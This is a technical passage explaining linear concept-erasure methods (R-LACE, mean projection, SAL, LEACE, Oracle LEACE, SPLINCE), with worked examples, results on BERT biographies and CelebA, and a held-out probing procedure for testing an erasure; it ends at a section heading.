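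### R-LACE: a game between a projection and a predictor

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* replaces the rounds with a single optimisation problem. The user chooses in advance how many dimensions, k, to remove. A predictor with weights θ tries to make its loss on the concept small, while an orthogonal projection P tries to make the same loss large:

min over θ, max over P in 𝒫ₖ, of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, g⁻¹(θ·Pxₙ))

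𝒫ₖ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove k dimensions, ℓ is the loss, and g⁻¹ turns a score into a prediction. For linear regression, g⁻¹ leaves the score unchanged, and for logistic regression, it converts the score into a probability. An eraser must prevent even a predictor trained after P is fixed from predicting the concept, so a candidate P is checked by freezing it and fitting a new θ.

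#### Cases with a closed form

The paper solves the game exactly for two types of loss. For linear regression on centred data, the best projection removes one direction, the covariance between the representation and the concept:

P = I − ccᵀ / (c·c), with c = Σₙ zₙxₙ

The best regression on the projected vectors then has a squared error equal to the variance of z, the same as the best constant prediction.

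The other solvable case covers losses in the form of a Rayleigh quotient, a ratio that depends on the direction of θ but not its length. Partial least squares, for example, finds the direction whose scores covary most with the concept. The solution removes the k leading eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix built from the covariances. INLP is also optimal for these losses because it finds the same eigenvectors, one per round.

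#### The relaxation for classifiers

The paper gives no closed form for logistic regression and searches for P by gradient steps instead. An obstacle is that 𝒫ₖ is not a convex set. In two dimensions, for example, averaging the projection onto the horizontal axis with the projection onto the vertical axis gives a map that halves every vector, and that map is not a projection. R-LACE, the relaxed version of the game, therefore allows all such averages. They form a set called the Fantope, which contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of dimensions kept. The algorithm alternates between three steps:

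1. Hold P fixed and change θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and change P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Return P to the Fantope by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1, with the shift chosen so that they have the right sum.

At the end, the algorithm turns P into a true projection by keeping only the leading eigenvectors.

The paper describes the relaxed game as convex–concave, a type that usually has a stable solution. This looks too optimistic, because such a game would need the loss to be concave in P. The score is linear in P, so a loss that is convex in the score is also convex in P. In the experiments the loss did not settle smoothly, so the researchers repeatedly froze P, trained θ to convergence and tested it on separate development data. They stopped when θ did no better than always guessing the majority class.

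The search worked well in practice. These are the results for BERT vectors of the biographies, first reduced to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Eraser | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
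| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

R-LACE needed to remove only one well-chosen direction, compared with about a hundred for INLP. The damage depends on more than the number of dimensions removed, since removing 100 lowered profession accuracy by 1.9 points with R-LACE and 7.2 points with INLP. It also depends on the network. When the researchers first trained BERT itself to predict professions, neither method lowered its accuracy of 85.1% by more than 0.2 points.

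Using R-LACE to remove one direction from the raw pixels of small face photographs brought linear classifiers for attributes such as glasses, smiles and beards to within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. For glasses, the projection added something like sunglasses to every face.

Belrose and colleagues proved a year later that guardedness is equivalent to equal class means, which gives an exact solution for logistic regression when the concept has two classes and the probe has a constant term. An orthogonal projection that removes one direction makes the two class means equal only if that direction is δ, so the exact solution is to project out δ. R-LACE approximates δ with gradient steps, but subtracting one class mean from the other gives it directly.

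### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection as a standalone method. For vectors with two-class labels, it computes the mean of each class and projects out the difference between them. It doesn't require training a classifier or choosing a number of rounds. For k classes, it removes the space spanned by the differences between one class's mean and each of the others, which has at most k − 1 dimensions.

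The researchers repeated Ravfogel and colleagues' gender experiments with mean projection and INLP. On the three groups of GloVe words, a linear classifier had 34.1% accuracy after mean projection and 34.9% after INLP, close to the one third expected from guessing among three equal groups. On the BERT biographies, profession accuracy was 75.2% after mean projection and 74.7% after INLP, a much smaller difference than the one between R-LACE and INLP.

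Removing many dimensions from word vectors can raise their score on SimLex-999, a test that compares the similarity of word vectors with human judgements, even if those dimensions have nothing to do with gender. INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied random projections after mean projection, they got the same improvement. Anyone who uses INLP to study the effect of a concept could therefore wrongly attribute to the concept a change that comes from the additional projections.

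Mean projection is sensitive to outliers. A few extreme points can pull a class mean away from the bulk of the class, and removing the difference between the means may leave most examples easy to classify. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where a threshold at zero is right 90% of the time, both class means are already zero, so mean projection has nothing to remove. That representation is linearly guarded, but not in the accuracy-based sense that Haghighatkhah and colleagues had in mind.

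Their alternative, Tukey median projection, replaces each class mean with the Tukey median, the point deepest inside the class. A point's depth is the smallest number of examples on one side of any flat boundary through it, counting those on the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, the medians are 1 and −1, so the method removes the whole axis and with it the threshold.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved that after Tukey median projection, any linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths. With n points in d dimensions, the median's depth is at least n/(d + 1). This guarantee is weak in high dimensions, but it is the best possible in the worst case, up to a constant factor. For 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, it guarantees only 25 errors among 15,000 words. Computing the median exactly takes too much computation at that size, so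 the researchers recommend mean projection in practice. Tukey median projection also does not generally make the class means equal, so it can fail to guard in the expected-loss sense.

### Spectral attribute removal

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), by Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), takes a singular value decomposition of Σxz, the cross-covariance matrix between the representation and the label. The left singular vectors are perpendicular directions in the representation, ordered by how strongly the representation covaries with the label along each one. SAL projects out the first n directions, where the user chooses n.

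For a two-class concept, SAL with n = 1 is the same as mean projection. If p is the share of examples labelled 1, then

Σxz = p(1 − p)δ

In the four biographies, p is one half and δ is (2, 0), so Σxz is (0.5, 0), as before. The only left singular vector with a non-zero singular value is therefore δ scaled to length one. Writing the label as a list of two numbers does not change this, because it only adds a column to Σxz that is the negative of the first. Belrose and colleagues note that SAL's original experiments all had two-class concepts and removed at most two directions. In exact arithmetic, a second direction has a singular value of zero, so removing it does not guard the concept further and may discard useful information.

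With more classes, the number of directions removed, n, matters. Suppose three classes are equally common and have means (4, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first singular vector is horizontal, because the largest differences between the means are horizontal. Projecting it out leaves the means at heights 0, 1 and −1, so a linear probe can still partly distinguish the classes. Removing the vertical direction as well makes the means equal. In general, SAL guards the concept when n equals the rank of Σxz, the number of non-zero singular values. The removed directions then span the columns of Σxz, so PΣxz = 0. Belrose and colleagues call this version full-rank SAL. They show that Fair PCA (Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023), which reduces dimensionality while preventing the remaining dimensions from separating groups linearly, can also achieve linear guardedness with suitable settings.

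#### The cost in dimensions for 18 classes

The difference between classifier weights and class means grows with the number of classes. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier INLP experiment on how much BERT relies on part of speech, erasing 18 coarse tags such as noun and verb from its internal vectors. INLP removed 18 dimensions per round, one for each tag. After 20 rounds it had reduced the rank of the representation by 360, nearly half of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common tag. LEACE, which makes a concept undetectable to linear classifiers with the smallest mean squared change to the representation, removed 17 dimensions.

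LEACE removes 17 dimensions because every word has exactly one of 18 tags. The 18 label coordinates therefore always add up to 1, and since a constant has zero covariance with anything, the 18 columns of Σxz add up to zero. At most 17 of them can be linearly independent. Full-rank SAL would remove the same 17 dimensions. LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP because it uses the class means. Its oblique projection makes the edit smaller but doesn't further reduce the number of dimensions.

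### What happens to features correlated with the concept

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) criticised erasers that rely on a classifier. Belrose and colleagues summarise its theoretical and experimental results as showing that INLP does needless "collateral damage" to useful parts of the representation that are orthogonal to the concept.

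The four biographies show one way this can happen. Suppose the second coordinate records something useful, such as the person's years of experience. Although it is orthogonal to δ and has the same mean for women and men, it correlates with the first coordinate, so the classifier subtracts it to cancel the variation the two share. INLP then treats the second coordinate as part of the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues' own experiment with tweets shows that erasing race does more damage when race and sentiment are more strongly correlated. They trained a network to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, then used INLP to erase the author's race, inferred from dialect. They kept the number of tweets equal across races and across sentiments, but varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English, with the opposite proportions among sad tweets.

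| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before INLP | After INLP | Gap between races before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The gap is the difference between the races in how often the classifier recognises a sentiment correctly. Some loss of accuracy is the purpose of the edit. In the last row, race alone predicts sentiment with 80% accuracy, and erasure should remove that shortcut. But accuracy fell to 67%, well below the 75% that the classifier reached on balanced data, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment as well. (A network trained on unbalanced tweets may also have learned less about sentiment in the first place.)

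Using the class means avoids removing the unnecessary dimensions that INLP removes, but it still removes any task information that lies along δ. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* compares erasers by task accuracy on the combination of task label and concept where that accuracy is lowest, once a linear probe can recover little of the concept. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird correlates with the background, this accuracy was 56.5% before erasure. It fell to 27.9% with INLP, 14.6% with R-LACE and 13.7% with LEACE. INLP may have scored higher partly because its erasure was incomplete, since its vectors still had a leakage score of 6.9%. On the biographies, accuracy fell from 78.8% to about 59.5% with all three methods, which were within 0.1 points of each other.

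*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proved that two projections with the same null space, such as full-rank SAL and LEACE, lose the same linear information about the task. If a new linear classifier is fitted to the output of each, with a strictly convex loss and no penalty on the weights, both classifiers make the same predictions, because an invertible linear map converts one set of projected vectors into the other. The predictions can differ when the classifier has a penalty on its weights, or when it is not retrained after the edit, as is usual for the later layers of a language model.

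## The smallest affine edit that guards a concept

Mean projection and full-rank SAL guard a concept with an orthogonal projection, but many other affine maps guard it too. The condition PΣxz = 0 specifies the directions that P must remove. It does not determine the range of P, the subspace that contains its outputs, and it does not restrict b.

Many erasers satisfy the condition. For a two-class concept in BERT's 768-dimensional space, it amounts to one equation per row of P, or 768 equations for a matrix with 589,824 entries. Choosing a useful eraser therefore requires a second criterion. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues chose the mean squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖², and derived a formula for the affine eraser that minimizes it.

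### Four points in the plane

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the problem with four points and a label z that is 1 or −1. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have z = 1, and the points (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have z = −1. The first coordinate x₁ is independent of z, and the second is x₂ = x₁ + z.

The overall mean is (0, 0), so b can be zero. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and Σxz is (0, 1). P must therefore send vertical vectors to zero, which means that its output cannot depend on x₂. Every linear map that guards the concept has the form

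(x₁, x₂) → (ax₁, cx₁)

for some numbers a and c. Since x₁ and z are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the mean squared change is

E[(ax₁ − x₁)² + (cx₁ − x₂)²] = (a − 1)² + (c − 1)² + 1

The mean squared change is smallest at a = c = 1, where it equals 1. This is the LEACE map, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁). The orthogonal projection has a = 1 and c = 0, so it replaces the second coordinate with zero, and its mean squared change is 2. Half of that change is avoidable, because x₁ carries no information about z but can reproduce part of x₂. The other half is the variance of z, which every eraser of this form must remove from x₂.

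### The formula

With hundreds of correlated coordinates, nobody can solve for the entries of P by inspection. Whitening makes the general problem about as easy as the small one. The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − m)

Here m is the mean of the representation and W is the whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of the square root of the covariance matrix Σxx. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and undoes the whitening. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣxz, the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with the label. The formula has five steps:

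1. Centre x by subtracting m.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by W.
3. Project it with Q, which keeps only the part that covaries with the label.
4. Unwhiten that part by multiplying it by W⁺.
5. Subtract it from the original x.

Written as Px + b, this edit has P = I − W⁺QW and b = m − Pm. Q leaves the columns of WΣxz unchanged, so W⁺QWΣxz = W⁺WΣxz = Σxz. Therefore PΣxz = Σxz − Σxz = 0, which proves the guarantee.

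For the four points, the rows of Σxx are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The rows of W are (3, −1) and (−1, 2), both divided by √5. WΣxz is the unit vector (−1, 2)/√5, and Q projects onto its direction. Unwhitening this vector gives (0, 1).

| Point | z | Whitened point × √5 | Component along (−1, 2)/√5 | Vector subtracted | LEACE | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 3) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
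| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−3, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (3, −1) | −1 | (0, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −3) | −1 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Mean squared change | | | | | 1 | 2 |

The component in the fourth column equals z exactly because z = x₂ − x₁ is a linear function of the point. A label is rarely an exact linear function of a real representation, so the component is usually only the best linear estimate of the label, up to scale.

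With two classes the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the class means and let w = Σxx⁺δ, where Σxx⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the covariance matrix. Then

r(x) = x − δ × (w·(x − m)) / (w·δ)

The vector w points in the same direction as the weights of a least-squares probe for the concept. LEACE therefore measures each example with the probe's weights and moves it along δ, the difference between the class means. Mean projection uses δ both to measure and to move examples, so it guards the concept with an unnecessarily large edit. A round of INLP with a least-squares probe uses w for both, so it usually fails to guard the concept. The three maps are the same when δ is an eigenvector of Σxx, because w and δ are then parallel.

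### Why the same eraser is optimal for every inner-product norm

Euclidean distance may be a poor measure of damage, because the next layer of a network could respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. An inner-product norm allows for this by measuring the squared length of a change v as vᵀMv, where the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. Setting M = I gives the ordinary Euclidean length. Setting M = Σxx⁺ gives the Mahalanobis length, which measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Belrose and colleagues note that such a norm can also locally approximate other measures of divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

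The formula above does not contain M, and Belrose and colleagues proved that the eraser it gives is optimal for every M. This is useful because nobody knows the right M for a given network.

The algebraic proof begins by choosing perpendicular axes in which M is diagonal. The squared length of the change is then a weighted sum of squared errors, one for each coordinate. Each output coordinate depends on a single row of P, and the condition PΣxz = 0 also applies to each row separately, so each row can be optimized on its own. Multiplying a row's error by a positive weight doesn't change which choice of that row minimizes it, so the solution doesn't depend on the weights.

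What remains is to find, for each coordinate xᵢ, the weighted sum of coordinates of x that is uncorrelated with z and closest to xᵢ on average. Assume that the data are centred. Whitening supplies coordinates u₁, u₂, … that are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1. Rotate them so that the first ℓ span the directions that covary with z and the rest have no covariance with z. Then write the original coordinate and its replacement in terms of them:

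xᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼuⱼ  and  x′ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ

Because the uⱼ are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared error is Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)². Guardedness requires aᵢⱼ = 0 for the first ℓ terms. The other coefficients are unrestricted, so the best choice is aᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ, which leaves no error in those terms. For every coordinate, the formula therefore drops the ℓ terms that covary with the label and keeps the rest.

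A second proof treats each coordinate of x as a vector in a space of random variables, with covariance as the dot product. LEACE replaces each coordinate with its perpendicular projection onto the variables that are uncorrelated with z. The projection is perpendicular in that space even though it moves the data points along slanted lines. Since projection is linear, LEACE also projects any weighted sum of coordinates this way, including the score of a linear classifier.

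The optimal P is unique apart from directions in which x never varies and directions to which M gives no weight. LEACE minimizes the average squared change, so an individual example may move further under LEACE than under another eraser. The proof does not cover norms that do not come from an inner product, such as the sum of absolute changes. No choice of M accounts for the distribution of a task label, so the smallest edit may not be the one that best preserves a given task.

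### Fitting the eraser to data

Fitting LEACE requires the means of x and z, the covariance Σxx and the cross-covariance Σxz. These are all averages, so a program can update them batch by batch and discard each batch afterwards. EleutherAI's software package, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, does this to handle datasets too large for memory. One object accumulates the statistics and computes the eraser on request, so it can update the eraser with new data without revisiting the old data.

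Fitting the eraser takes memory proportional to d², where d is the number of coordinates, because Σxx has d² entries. The finished eraser takes memory proportional to d × k for k classes, because W⁺QW has rank at most k − 1 and can be stored as two vectors of length d per removed direction. For a representation with 4,096 coordinates and the 18 part-of-speech tags, Σxx has about 16.8 million entries, while the eraser needs 17 pairs of vectors and the mean, about 143,000 numbers. The slowest step is computing the matrix square root, which takes time roughly proportional to d³ but is done only once. Applying the eraser then takes a few dot products per example.

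Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, which fails where the standard deviation is zero. Such directions are common. An earlier erasure leaves some, for instance, and so does any dataset with fewer examples than coordinates. The pseudoinverse handles them by dividing only where the variance is positive and returning zero elsewhere. The guarantee on the fitting data is unaffected, because a direction without variance cannot covary with the label. The eraser passes the corresponding part of x through unchanged. (In floating-point arithmetic the program also needs a cut-off for treating a very small variance as zero, since dividing by its square root would magnify rounding errors.)

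Applying one eraser after the other can erase two concepts. The second eraser cannot undo the first, because equal class means stay equal under any affine map.

With a small dataset of, say, 500 examples and 768 coordinates, the estimated covariance has rank at most 499, so at least 269 directions appear to have no variance. A least-squares probe can usually fit every label exactly, even if the labels are random. The vector w in the two-class formula comes from that overfitted probe, so the edit on a new example depends partly on noise. This problem is separate from the sampling error in the class means, which leaves some of the concept linearly detectable on held-out data.

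Shrinkage is a standard remedy for unreliable covariance estimates. It replaces Σxx, for the purpose of whitening, with

(1 − α)Σxx + αsI

where s is the average variance of a coordinate and α is between 0 and 1. The check that PΣxz = 0 works for any invertible W, so shrinkage does not weaken the guarantee on the fitting data. It only changes the range of P. At α = 0 the result is LEACE, and at α = 1 the whitening does nothing and the result is the orthogonal projection. For the four points with α = 0.5, the eraser sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.4x₁), with a mean squared change of 1.36. With exact covariances this is a pure loss compared with LEACE. With noisy ones, the eraser relies less on correlations that may not exist outside the sample.

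EleutherAI's package page includes a check of the guarantee. The check generates 2,048 synthetic examples with 128 coordinates and two classes, fits a logistic regression, and confirms that its largest weight exceeds 0.1. After erasure, a newly fitted logistic regression has no weight larger than 0.0001. The check fits both regressions to the same examples it used to fit the eraser, so it confirms the algebra and the code but does not measure performance on new data.

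### Oracle LEACE

LEACE needs labels only for fitting. Afterwards it edits examples whose labels are unknown, and has to work from x alone. If the true label of every example is available, a smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues derived the smallest one and called it Oracle LEACE:

x′ = x − ΣxzΣzz⁺(z − E[z])

Σzz is the covariance matrix of the label. The subtracted term is the centred prediction of a linear regression that predicts the representation from the label, the reverse of the usual direction. The output x′ is the residual of this regression plus the constant E[x], which preserves the overall mean. Least-squares residuals are always uncorrelated with the predictors, so x′ has zero covariance with z. As with ordinary LEACE, and for the same reason, the edit is the smallest one under every inner-product norm.

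When z is a class label, the regression predicts the mean of each example's class. Oracle LEACE then shifts each class as a block until its mean reaches the overall mean. In a post on the method, EleutherAI gives the two-class case as

x′ = x + (p − z)δ

where z is 0 or 1 and p is the share of examples labelled 1. With balanced classes, every example moves by half of δ, in opposite directions for the two classes.

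The two-class formulas also show how much not knowing the label increases the edit. The mean squared change is p(1 − p)‖δ‖² for Oracle LEACE and ‖δ‖²/(δ·Σxx⁺δ) for LEACE. The first divided by the second is R², the share of the label's variance that a least-squares probe explains on the original representation. If the probe explains all of the variance, as with the four points, the two erasers make the same edit. If it explains a quarter, LEACE's mean squared change is four times Oracle LEACE's.

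A one-dimensional example shows how Oracle LEACE can make a smaller edit than LEACE. Suppose class A has points at 3 and −1, and class B has points at 1 and −3, all equally common. Because there is only one direction to erase, LEACE sends every point to 0, with a mean squared change of 5. Oracle LEACE moves class A down by 1 and class B up by 1, which puts both classes at 2 and −2, with a mean squared change of 1. A probe's R² on the original points is 0.2.

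The oracle edit has a serious drawback. Because its output depends on the label, it can make the class easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a binary feature equals 1 for half of class A and three quarters of class B. No classifier using this feature can be more than 62.5% accurate. Oracle LEACE adds 0.125 to the feature for class A and subtracts 0.125 for class B. Class A then has the values 0.125 and 1.125, and class B has −0.125 and 0.875. The class means are now equal, but the classes share no values, so a nonlinear classifier can be right every time.

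EleutherAI saw this in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on data edited by Oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The post advises against training deep networks on such data and suggests using the method on the activations of a frozen network, which cannot adapt to the traces. LEACE, by contrast, applies the same function to every x without using the label, so its output cannot have more mutual information with z than its input had.

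### Gender accuracy against edit size

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and R-LACE on the BERT biographies, with gender as the concept. They took the last-layer vector of each biography from a frozen BERT, applied an eraser, and trained a logistic regression to predict gender from the result. They recorded the classifier's accuracy and the mean squared distance between the edited and original vectors. For INLP and R-LACE, they tried eight settings for the number of dimensions to remove, from 1 to 100. LEACE has no such setting and removes one dimension because there are two classes.

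Only LEACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster because it needs no gradient steps.

The theory predicts most of these results. R-LACE with one dimension approximates mean projection, so a good run should nearly guard the concept, and Belrose and colleagues found its solution very close to theirs. Each extra round that INLP needs enlarges the edit. The comparison left out mean projection, which also guards gender exactly, so we cannot separate the benefit of using the class means from the benefit of the oblique projection. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for choosing a closed-form eraser over the iterative ones than for LEACE's particular choice of range.

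### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE keeps the representation as close as possible to the original, regardless of how it will be used. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a classifier that screens job applications. Many professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender from the representation of a CV can also remove information about profession. Earlier methods that tried to protect task information removed a different subspace and so lost linear guardedness.

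Holstege and colleagues kept the guarantee and used the freedom in the range. Their eraser, SPLINCE (SPLICE in the first version of the paper), minimises the same mean squared change as LEACE under two conditions:

PΣxz = 0  and  PΣxy = Σxy

The second condition leaves the covariance between the representation and the task label y exactly as it was. The solution for centred data is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

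U and V each have perpendicular unit vectors as columns. The columns of U span everything in the whitened representation that is perpendicular to the concept directions, which are the columns of WΣxz. The columns of V span the task directions, which are the columns of WΣxy, together with everything perpendicular to both the concept and the task directions. The matrix V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ moves each whitened vector parallel to the concept directions until it reaches the subspace spanned by V. LEACE moves it along the same directions to the nearest point in the subspace spanned by U. When the data are not centred, SPLINCE adds b = m − Pm, as LEACE does.

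*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out that preserving only the length of Σxy would in general be a weaker condition than preserving all of it, since the vector's direction could then change.

If the four points have a task label y that is 1 for (1, 2) and 0 for the other three, Σxy is (0.25, 0.5). The null space of P is still vertical, and the range of P must contain the direction (1, 2), so SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 2x₁). This keeps the covariance with y at (0.25, 0.5), whereas LEACE changes it to (0.25, 0.25). SPLINCE's mean squared change is 2, twice that of LEACE and the same as that of the orthogonal projection.

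#### When the two conditions conflict

P cannot meet both conditions if the concept and the task share a direction, because it would have to delete that direction and also keep it. SPLINCE therefore requires that the column spaces of WΣxz and WΣxy share only the zero vector. For two-class labels, this means the difference in means between the concept classes must not be parallel to the difference in means between the task classes.

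Exact overlap is unlikely in real data, but near overlap requires a large edit. Suppose the task label for the four points is y = z + 0.1x₁, which is almost the same as the concept. Σxy is (0.1, 1.1), so SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 11x₁), and the mean squared change is 101. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with y by greatly magnifying the small part of the task signal that is unrelated to z.

At the other extreme, SPLINCE coincides with LEACE when the concept and task directions are perpendicular after whitening, which happens when the best linear predictions of z and y from x are uncorrelated. Being perpendicular before whitening is not enough. If y = x₁ − z, for example, Σxy is (1, 0), which is perpendicular to Σxz, but SPLINCE gives the orthogonal projection (x₁, 0), while LEACE still gives (x₁, x₁).

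#### Experiments with correlated tasks and concepts

Holstege and colleagues compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL on two classification problems. All three erasers guard the concept by using the same null space, so any difference in their results must come from their ranges.

In the first problem, the task was to predict from the biographies whether a person is a professor, and the concept was gender. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and applied each eraser to its last layer. In the second, the task was to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the concept was its language, which was English, German or French. The vectors came from multilingual E5, a text-embedding model. For both problems, they built training sets with different degrees of correlation between the task and the concept, and a test set with no correlation. After erasure, they trained a logistic regression with a penalty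 on large weights, and chose the strength of the penalty using validation data. They measured overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any combination of task label and concept value.

They expected SPLINCE's advantage to grow with the correlation, because the concept and task directions become more aligned, so deleting one removes more of the other. They report that SPLINCE outperformed the other erasers on the biographies and improved fairness in a highly imbalanced setting. In separate experiments, they edited the last layer of language models without retraining it. SPLINCE removed stereotypes while preserving factual information that correlates with them, and it did better on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations.

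### When the choice of range matters

If the researchers had retrained those classifiers without a penalty, the choice of eraser would have made no difference, because projections with the same null space remove the same linear information about the task. Holstege and colleagues confirmed this theorem experimentally.

The table uses the four points to show what changes in other circumstances. It gives predictions of y, which is 1 for (1, 2) and 0 otherwise, from three linear regressions. The first two are refitted after erasure, the first without a penalty and the second with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights, excluding the constant. The third is the regression fitted to the original points, 0.25 + 0.25x₂, applied to the edited points without refitting. Each cell gives the prediction where x₁ = 1, then where x₁ = −1.

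| Eraser | Output | Refitted, no penalty | Refitted, with penalty | Not refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (x₁, 0) | 0.5, 0 | 0.375, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | 0.5, 0 | 0.417, 0.083 | 0.5, 0 |
| SPLINCE | (x₁, 2x₁) | 0.5, 0 | 0.458, 0.042 | 0.75, −0.25 |

Without a penalty, all three regressions predict 0.5 where x₁ = 1. One of the two points there has y = 1, and after erasure no classifier can distinguish them.

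With a penalty on the weights, the predictions depend on how long the edited vectors are in the directions that matter for the task. SPLINCE's vectors are the longest in this example, so they need the smallest weight to produce a given prediction, and the penalty has the least effect on them. Weakening the penalty for the other two erasers would remove the difference here. But with many dimensions, the penalty affects some directions more than others, and tuning its overall strength cannot fully correct for that.

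The last column is the relevant one for a network that stays frozen. The mean squared error there is 0.125 with LEACE and 0.1875 with each of the others, including SPLINCE. LEACE's predictions also match those of the refitted regression. This is because LEACE projects the score of any linear classifier onto the variables that are uncorrelated with the concept. If the frozen classifier is the best least-squares predictor of y on the original data, the projected score is the best one still possible after erasure. So for a frozen least-squares regression on data like the fitting data, no eraser with the same null space can predict better than LEACE.

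This argument is consistent with Holstege and colleagues' results. Their classification test sets removed the correlation between task and concept, so the training data no longer determined which predictor was best. The last layers of their language models were trained with a different loss, to predict words rather than the task label. SPLINCE may well be the better choice in such cases, if the user can name the task in advance and has labels for it.

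## Testing an erasure with new probes

An eraser computed from class means completely prevents linear classifiers from detecting a concept in the data used to fit the eraser. On other examples the class means differ slightly, so some linearly detectable information about the concept usually remains. To measure it, researchers train a new probe on edited vectors and test it on other edited vectors that were not used to fit the eraser or train the probe.

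### The procedure

A sound test has six steps:

1. Divide the examples into three parts, for fitting the eraser, training the probe and computing the final score. Keep all examples from one person or source in the same part.
2. Fit the eraser on the first part and apply it unchanged to the other two.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors of the second part, setting some aside to choose its settings, such as the penalty on large weights.
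4. Score the probe on the third part and compare the result with the best constant guess.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the unedited vectors, and again with vectors edited by a random projection that removes the same number of dimensions.
6. Rotate the parts so that every example is in the test part once, and average the scores.

He and colleagues use a split of this kind on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with labels for attributes such as glasses and smiling. They divide the people into five groups and hold out each group in turn for the final score. They use photographs of 80% of the remaining people for the eraser and photographs of the other 20% for the probe, keeping a tenth of each share for validation.

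CelebA has about 20 photographs per person, so splitting them at random would put nearly everyone in both the probe's training data and the test data. A probe could then score well by recognising a face and repeating the label it learned for that person. Datasets with several scans of one patient or several answers to one question have the same problem.

The constant guess's score in step 4 is the share of the most common class for accuracy, and the trivially attainable loss for cross-entropy. Testing the probe on the unedited vectors in step 5 shows whether it can detect the concept at all. If it fails on those too, its failure after erasure is not evidence that the eraser worked.

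The random projection shows how much of the drop comes from losing dimensions of any kind. *LEACE* uses this control in its experiments on language models. But a random edit of the same rank can be smaller than the eraser's, because a random direction usually contains little of the variance. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore uses random edits with the same energy as the eraser's. It uses LEACE to erase negation from BERT's vectors, then measures how far the distances within minimal pairs (pairs of sentences that differ in one respect) collapse. At layer 11 the relative collapse was 0.099, compared with 0.001 for the random edits.

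### Why the probe must be new

A probe trained before the edit can fail even if the edit removes nothing. In the four invented biographies, the first coordinate minus the second is 2 for women and 0 for men, so the rule "above 1 means a woman" is always right. If every vector is replaced with its negative, the difference becomes −2 for women and stays 0 for men. The old rule then classifies everyone as a man, but a new probe trained on the edited vectors separates the two groups perfectly.

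The many rounds of INLP are a real example, since defeating one classifier often leaves the next one able to predict the concept.

### Why a probe on the fitting data always fails

The theorem that equal class means imply linear guardedness holds for any distribution, including one that gives equal weight to each example in the fitting data. LEACE, mean projection, full-rank SAL and SPLINCE all make the class means equal on that data. The best logistic regression on the fitting data therefore makes a constant prediction, with accuracy equal to the majority-class rate and an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

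He and colleagues trained and scored linear probes on the same data used to fit LEACE, for 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, five folds and four image models. Every AUROC was exactly 0.5. This result follows from the algebra, whether the eraser was fitted on 20 examples or 20 million, so it provides no evidence about how well the erasure works on new data.

The probe needs training examples that were not used to fit the eraser. A probe trained on the eraser's fitting data is constant, so it scores at chance on any test set, however much leakage there is. The procedure therefore divides the data into three parts, one for fitting the eraser, one for training the probe, and one for testing it.

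### How much linear leakage remains on held-out data

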